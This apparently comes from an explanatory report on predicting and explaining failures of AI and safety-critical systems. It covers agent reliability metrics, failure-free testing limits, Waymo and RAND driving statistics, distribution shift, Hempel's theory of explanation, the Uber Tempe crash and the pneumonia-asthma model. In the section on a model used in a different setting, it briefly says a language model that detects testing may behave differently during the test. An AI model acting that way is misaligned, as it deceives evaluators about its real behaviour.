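Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Coverage could be 95% for nine-tenths of patients and only 45% for the rest, who might have a rare condition. The guarantee also does not establish how often the classifier is right when it lists a single diagnosis, which is when a clinician is most likely to act on it. If 50 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis and all ten permitted errors fall among them, the error rate for those 50 is 20%. A safety case that cites conformal prediction therefore needs evidence about the groups and decisions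 that matter, as well as the overall figure.

### Agents that attempt the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Such errors can distort measurements of predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

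Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve metrics from these results, and these included calibration, AUROC and the Brier score.

Another metric, outcome consistency, is $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ averaged over tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The early finding that consistency ranged from 30% to 75% used that formula, and the corrected averages range from 0.55 to 0.87.

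An agent can also score high on consistency by constantly failing. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent gets only 12.9% of answers correct but shares the top consistency score of 0.84.

The table compares two OpenAI models, using figures from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, together with the GAIA results. Princeton subtracts the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, but the table gives the Brier score itself, so lower is better. The last row shows the score of a forecaster who predicts the agent's average success rate for every task, as in the example of the erratic car.

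| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Brier score of the agent's confidence | 0.305 | 0.156 | 0.20 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.239 | 0.163 | 0.234 |

GPT-5.2's confidence had a higher error than a constant forecast would have had. GPT-5.5's confidence had a lower error than the constant forecast on both sets of tasks, but the difference on τ-bench was small, and 26 tasks are too few to draw a strong conclusion from it.

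Repeated attempts also show how much of the forecasting error is unavoidable. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $q$, a forecaster who sees only the task cannot score better than $q(1-q)$ on it. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the average of $q(1-q)$, so the lowest possible score is (1 − consistency)/4. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, this is 0.10, or about 0.125 after correcting for the small number of attempts. A perfect forecaster could therefore remove roughly half of the constant forecast's error of 0.234. The other half comes from variation between the agent's attempts, so reducing it would require a more consistent agent.

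Across the 15 agents, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy considerably for some agents, so a forecast based on one wording may not hold for another.

The main weakness of these measurements for safety is that the agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, when a refund had already gone out. Such a rating can prompt a person to check the work, but it can't prevent an irreversible action.

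In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether reliability will still matter once agents are accurate enough. They reject the suggestion that users could tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were unpredictable. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also concede that a linear projection of current trends would bring agents to full reliability in three years, although they do not expect progress to be linear.

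### Forecasting success from the demands of a task

An assessor can forecast before the system acts, but it has to work on tasks unlike those in its training data. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to meet this requirement by describing every task in the same terms. They wrote 18 scales that rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or modelling what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top level of 5 and above. A nineteenth measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

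OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 19 dimensions. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The same scales can measure a model's ability, defined as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 2 and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the gap in logical reasoning explains why.

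To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results are combined) on the 19 ratings, separately for each of 15 language models. They compared this method with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model trained to predict success directly from the text. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models.

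| Source of the test questions | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings were no better than those from the trained Llama model, though training on the ratings took four seconds instead of 300 hours. The ratings did better on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, predictions from the summary of the words were slightly worse than chance, presumably because the predictor had learned which topics went with success in the old benchmarks. The demand ratings also stayed better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the trained Llama model.

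These results matter for operating envelopes because people can read and check a limit such as "no questions above level 3 in quantitative reasoning". But an AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The study covered only written questions, did not test actions or measure harm, and used models from early 2025 or before. *Scales++* (2025) has since used the same kind of ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions.

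The decline on new benchmarks was steepest for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to gaps in the test data, which contained few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If they are right, adding harder questions should make these models more predictable, but the study did not test this.

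## Why is testing not enough to predict rare or unfamiliar failures?

Forecasters learn to predict failures by studying past ones, but a safety-critical system should have very few. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had too few questions that the best language models got wrong. Testers of flight controls or medical devices may see no failures at all, and then have to decide how much they can infer from a clean record.

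### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tries its ventilator model on 300 patients and the model never gives dangerous advice. The true rate of dangerous advice could still be above zero. If the probability is $p$ for each patient, and the results for different patients are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ patients without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the trial leaves reasonably possible, statisticians look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

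$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the resulting 95% upper limit on the failure rate the rule of three. After 300 results with no failures, the limit is 1%, and a model that endangers one patient in a hundred would pass this trial about once in twenty attempts. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the trial raises the 3 to about 4.7.

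The same rule applies to a system that runs continuously. If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of running for $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ after such a run is $3/t$.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and an airliner has many critical systems.

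By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours on average. This would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 340 years with a thousand units running in parallel. If even one failure occurred in that time, the test would no longer support the claim at 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

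Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether developers could plot the falling failure rate as they fix faults, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) They explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that seldom cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

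Developers also have to show that a repair has not introduced a new fault, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to do this seems to be another long run without failures. This is difficult for neural networks because retraining can change every weight, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero each time.

Systems that receive few inputs are much easier to test, because the test depends on the number of trials rather than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month, and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it to that target would take a million years. A diagnostic classifier that a clinic uses a few times a day is closer to the monthly system. But even the 16-day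 test needs about 14 million cases, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. For extubation, establishing the right answers may be harder than running enough trials, because clinicians disagree.

### Track records, redundancy and proof

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone. They may also draw on past success with the same methods, built-in backups or a proof that part of the design is correct. Littlewood and Strigini examine how far such evidence can make up for a shortage of testing. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in.

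An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure should believe that it will survive another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A billion hours of operation without failure justify only even odds that the system will run another billion hours without failure. An observer who was already confident can claim better odds, but that confidence needs a basis other than the test. For example, if testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure, they would need to be almost that confident before the test began.

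A developer's track record gives only limited support for trusting its next system. If a method has produced an adequate system $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, this leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system will be inadequate. This estimate also depends on the new project resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

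Redundancy works well against worn-out parts, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time, but it works less well against design errors. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two image classifiers would probably share this weakness, especially if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

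A proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. To prove that a pedestrian detector works, someone would first have to define a pedestrian in mathematical terms.

Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these kinds of evidence improves confidence, but not dramatically. Standards bodies have long known about this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

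Engineers disagree about what to do when testing cannot prove that software has a low enough failure rate. Some would stop using failure probabilities for software, while others would keep certifying systems by the quality of their development process. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject both positions. They argue that good practice makes a low failure rate more likely, but that nobody can say how much more likely without using probabilities. They would prefer makers to admit that confidence is limited, so that society can refuse the system, accept it on those terms, or set a less demanding target and defend it openly as a political choice. They also deny having proposed a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do.

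### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

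That distance is the minimum. Cars exactly as safe as the average human driver would cause about three deaths over it and have only a 5% chance of passing. To measure their death rate to within 20%, testers would have to wait for about 96 deaths, and the same hundred cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. Safer cars would need even longer tests because their failures are rarer.

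In December 2025, a participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why anyone should assume a hundred cars. Driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 100,000 cars would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in defense of the RAND argument and stated its main assumption, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes in the meantime.

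By the end of March 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 220.6 million miles in five American urban areas. The company reports 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By its figures, that is about three such crashes instead of about 50. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Data from fleets this large can settle how driverless cars compare with human drivers on events as common as these crashes.

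Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because its mileage was still too low for a statistically significant result. Its totals also combine every version of the software since the service began, because separate figures for each version would have less statistical power. Combining them is sensible for judging the overall effect on road safety, but anyone using the totals to decide whether to release the next version has to assume that it drives much like its predecessors.

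Fleet data also come too late for the initial decision to deploy, because collecting them already exposes other road users to the risk. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether a version is ready, then checks that judgement against the fleet's record.

Simulation can test a system before it puts anyone at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system into the simulated scenes. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests practical, but they say engineers must then trust both the simulator and the "test oracle", which decides whether each output was correct. For example, if simulated rain scatters light differently from real rain, running more simulated miles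 will not reveal the difference.

### The same model in a different city

Every calculation so far assumes that use will resemble the test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses a system's failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. If similar inputs are put into groups, the sum becomes

$$\lambda = \sum_k w_k \lambda_k$$

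where $w_k$ is the share of condition $k$ in everything the system encounters, and $\lambda_k$ is its failure rate in that condition. The model determines each $\lambda_k$, but the surroundings determine the weights. Take an imaginary pedestrian detector that a company tests in a dry city and then sells to a wet one.

| Condition | Missed pedestrians per 100,000 encounters | Share of encounters, dry city | Share of encounters, wet city |
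|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Dry night | 10 | 9% | 25% |
| Wet night | 200 | 1% | 15% |

In the dry city, the detector misses 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.8 pedestrians per 100,000 encounters. In the wet city, it misses 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 200 = 33.1. The failure rate is almost nine times as high in the wet city, even though the network's weights are the same.

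The rule of three does not show whether a detector will miss more people in conditions where it wasn't tested. Suppose the company tests the detector on 30,000 encounters in the dry city. There is about a one-in-three chance that it misses nobody. If so, the rule gives an upper limit of 10 misses per 100,000 encounters. The real rate is below that limit in the dry city but more than three times the limit in the wet city.

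A careful tester would calculate a separate limit for each condition and apply the new weights. But only about 300 of the 30,000 encounters were on wet nights, so the upper limit for wet nights is 3/300, or 1,000 misses per 100,000. Since wet nights make up 15% of encounters in the new city, they alone could account for up to 150 misses per 100,000 encounters there. The tester now knows that more wet-night testing is necessary, but only because somebody recorded the weather. If the detector's real weakness were reflective clothing, which nobody recorded, the tester could not find it from the table.

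Reweighting cannot help with a condition that never came up in the test. If it snows in the new city but never snowed during the test, the sum has no $\lambda_k$ for snow. The right answer for a familiar input can also change. If a hospital switches to a sedative that affects breathing less, a sedation score that used to mean "continue ventilation" may now describe a patient who is ready for extubation. The ventilator model receives the same numbers as before and gives advice that is now wrong. A language model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently during the test.

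Burton adds that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Burton thinks pass rates will usually not be enough for a safety argument, and that developers also need evidence about the model weaknesses that lead to errors.

A system can sometimes cope with new surroundings. Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where the road layout and traffic differ from those of its earlier cities. This is good evidence that the system coped with the move, but Waymo obtained it only after its cars were driving there. The evidence also covers a limited range of changes. Waymo says that its cities have no significant snowfall and that the comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) cited analysts who pointed out that the cars drive only on urban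 roads the company has already mapped.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

In these examples, testers assume nothing about how the pedestrian detector works. They might predict an agent's behaviour better if they treated it as having beliefs and a goal. Someone who has seen a colleague take an umbrella on rainy mornings can guess what the colleague will do on a rainy evening, even without having seen them on one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out the limits of this kind of reasoning.

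Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what.
- Its world model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where the observer has watched it.
- It chooses whatever its world model says will give the best result on average.
- The observer knows what counts as a good result and has unlimited data on the agent's decisions and their effects.

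The observer then learns that something in the setting will change. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the original setting, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level, and the AI knows exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The paper gives two world models that fit the original data equally well:

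| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, one world model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, the other world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one world model will choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the other will choose A. The observer could not determine which AI this is from any amount of data from the original setting.

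The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at that level, and the data show how they respond. Among them, B produces more good outcomes than A, and the difference equals 20% of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure, so the AI might predict that B would help all of them and A none, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 to 20 + 60 = +80 percentage points. Since this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

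The observer can predict the choice only when the advantage in the cases already seen is larger than the share of cases not yet seen. If 90% of patients had naturally had that blood pressure, and B's advantage among them had again amounted to 20% of all patients, the worst case would be 20 − 10 = +10 points, and the AI would certainly choose B. The paper also proves that if the observer knows only that blood pressure will change, and not how, they cannot use past behaviour to rule anything out.

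Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. When the paper allows the AI's beliefs to differ slightly from the true probabilities, the range widens to between −55 and +88 points. An AI might also have learned to pursue something that only correlates with good outcomes. If the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to good outcomes, the range covers every possible value.

These results allow for every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones. But training may favour simple models that carry over sensibly to new settings, so people may predict agents better in practice than the theorem guarantees. A safety case that relied on this would need evidence about which world models training produces, and behaviour in the original setting cannot provide that evidence.

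Some kinds of extra knowledge narrow the range, such as behaviour from several different settings, provided the agent is grounded in each, or data about the new patients. In one of the paper's examples, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% have high blood pressure instead of 40%. Knowing the 90% figure narrows the range, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

Knowing the cause-and-effect relationships in the AI's world model can help the observer much more. The observer could not generalise from the 40% to the 60% because the AI might believe that some hidden factor, such as fitness, affects both blood pressure and the response to treatment. If the observer knew that the AI believed there was no such factor, the patients already at that blood pressure would be a fair guide to the rest. Among them, A worked for half and B for all, so the AI would expect B to do better by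 50 percentage points, and the observer could predict its choice with certainty. Whether an explanation of a trained network can supply such knowledge is a separate question.

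## What does explanation add to prediction, and can either do without the other?

The observer in the blood-pressure example could predict the medical AI's choice only after learning what the AI believed about causes. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how closely explanation and prediction are connected. The encyclopedia entry *Carl Hempel* calls Hempel the principal proponent of the "covering law" theory of explanation. He thought that explanations and predictions had the same logical form.

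Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a thermometer. Someone plunges it into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the column sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines particular facts ($C$), such as the hot water, with general laws ($L$), such as the law of thermal expansion. Together they logically entail a description of the event ($E$):

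$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\; L_1,\dots,L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

Hempel and Oppenheim also require that the derivation needs the laws, that observation could test the premises, and that the premises are true. None of these conditions refers to time. The same argument is an explanation if someone supplies the facts and laws after the mercury has moved, and a prediction if someone derives $E$ beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is incomplete unless its premises, had anyone considered them in time, could have been used to predict the event.

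### Barometers, flagpoles and burst tyres

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure accompanies the storm and also moves the needle. Flagpoles raise a similar problem. Given the sun's height in the sky, we can calculate a shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both calculations fit Hempel's scheme, but only the pole explains the shadow. *Robert Marchand is not only a good cyclist at his age* (2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's diagnosis that the causal process runs only from pole to shadow, because the pole blocks light that would otherwise reach the ground.

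Other examples suggest that people can explain events they could not have predicted. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a car that overturns because a tyre bursts at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone. They argue that this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the laws and most of the conditions, and that a complete one would have allowed a prediction.

Michael Scriven, one of Hempel's early critics, raised the harder case of paresis, a kind of brain damage that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. The infection seems to explain why a patient has paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who knew about the infection would have predicted that this patient wouldn't either. Hempel could again answer that the explanation is unfinished, but doctors were satisfied with it and could use it to decide whom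 to treat. In later work, Hempel continued to defend the claim that a full explanation could have served as a prediction, but treated the reverse claim, that a prediction could have served as an explanation, as an open question.

Explanation matters for safety because it can show which changes in conditions would make a prediction unreliable. Suppose two sailors at sea level forecast storms from a barometer equally well, but only one knows that it measures air pressure. If they carry it up a mountain, the needle falls although no storm is coming. The sailor who has only matched readings to storms takes shelter needlessly, while the other remembers that pressure also falls with height and corrects for it.

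### Four combinations

A system can be explainable without being predictable, and the reverse. The table has one real system for each combination.

| | People could anticipate where it would succeed | People did not anticipate where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **People can give the reasons for its behaviour** | CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk | Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 |
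| **People cannot give the reasons** | Stockfish, a chess program | Neural networks for pneumonia risk in the 1990s |

CHADS₂ is a score for patients with a common heart rhythm disorder. A doctor adds one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke, so anyone can see why a patient scored 3. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) mentions it among medical scores that practitioners have used for decades and understand well.

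Stockfish uses a neural network to judge chess positions. Nobody can fully explain these judgements, but we can predict that Stockfish will beat any human player. We can predict this without an explanation because the rules of chess don't change. Safety-critical systems are harder to predict this way because conditions on roads and in hospitals do change.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had done. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

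| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
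| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Even if it had labelled her a pedestrian, it was not designed to anticipate that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing only by tracking her as a pedestrian without changing the label.

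With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because it worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the software started to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed. Its engineers had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever their software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations on the pedestrian's movements.

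Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every run had used the same software without help from an operator, the rule of three would only have put an upper bound of about one in 17,000 runs on the rate of such crashes. Yet the information that explains the crash existed beforehand. Operators had encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it. The software's design included the rules about labels and discarded records. An engineer could probably have worked out the danger on paper by asking how those rules would apply to someone wheeling a bicycle across the road. The NTSB also concluded that Uber should have anticipated such crossings. In this respect the crash supports Hempel, since the premises of the later explanation could have been used to predict it.

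The explanation later helped with prediction. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allow for mid-block crossings and brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence about one crash in Tempe, but Uber made several changes at once, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of each.

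Most of the explanation also comes from rules engineers wrote. The NTSB is much less specific about why the labels kept changing, and refers to the general difficulty of identifying objects. An accident caused entirely by a neural network would have been harder to explain this well.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's details.

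A less accurate model, which learned readable rules from the data, then produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. When the researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the project. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted asthmatics at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

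Testing had not exposed the problem because the patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. Suppose that of 1,000 asthmatic patients, 50 would die with intensive care and 200 without it. A model trained on the records of a hospital that gives them intensive care puts their risk at 5%, and the test data confirm that figure. The average risk for all patients in the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed was about 11%, so the model marks the asthmatic patients as good candidates for treatment at home. If the hospital sends them home, they lose the intensive care that had kept their risk at 5%, and 200 die instead of 50.

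The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they shelved the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find its weight for asthma and change it.

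Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to some of the data, covering 14,199 patients, with a model that adds up separate contributions to a risk score:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts. The model uses only ten pairs. Doctors can inspect every curve, and they can delete or redraw one without changing the others because the contributions are added together.

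The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to reduce the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients were also treated sooner or more intensively, but say this needs checking. The curve for heart rate revealed a fault in the records, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

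Correcting the asthma curve would probably lower the model's test score slightly, because the pattern holds for the test patients. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such patterns raises a model's score on a test set.

An image classifier can make the same kind of error by relying on a cue with no medical or physical meaning. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions "Clever Hans" effects, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an example in a classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of many of the horse photographs. Without the tag, it no longer recognised the horse, and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The classifier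 had done well in ordinary testing because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags. The researchers noticed the problem using a heat map of the influential pixels, a post-hoc method whose reliability needs to be checked separately.

### Is validated accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors and regulators should give proven accuracy more weight than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London thinks doctors know too little about the causes of many diseases for explanations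 to be a good guide. He argues that regulators should approve a model for the specific tasks on which trials have confirmed its accuracy, because insisting on a readable but less accurate model would mean more missed diagnoses.

London also reads the asthma case differently. A model that gives asthmatic patients a lower risk of dying under standard care is correct, and the error is using its predictions to decide who needs that care. A hospital could avoid this error by determining which uses its data can support and limiting the model to those uses.

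Caruana agrees with part of this, and says the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer. The disagreement is about how a hospital would discover that it was asking the wrong question. Someone could in principle have noticed that the records described patients who had already received treatment, but a team with doctors on it noticed only when a readable rule made the consequence obvious. The trials that London recommends would also have uncovered the problem, but they would have harmed asthmatic patients.

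The comparison with aspirin supports London's argument less than it seems to, because aspirin trials test the effect of giving people aspirin, while nobody had tested the effect of following the pneumonia model's advice. The model's accuracy was measured by comparing its forecasts with the results of decisions that doctors had made without it. London wants prospective trials for this reason, and there would be a much stronger case for using a model without an explanation if it had passed one.

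A readable model also need not be less accurate. On the pneumonia data, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best opaque model tested. When Caruana and colleagues used the same approach to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783 and the best opaque model scored 0.784. But both datasets were records with named entries such as age and blood pressure. An additive model of individual pixels would do badly at reading X-rays, so the conflict between readability and accuracy that worries London is more likely to arise with images.

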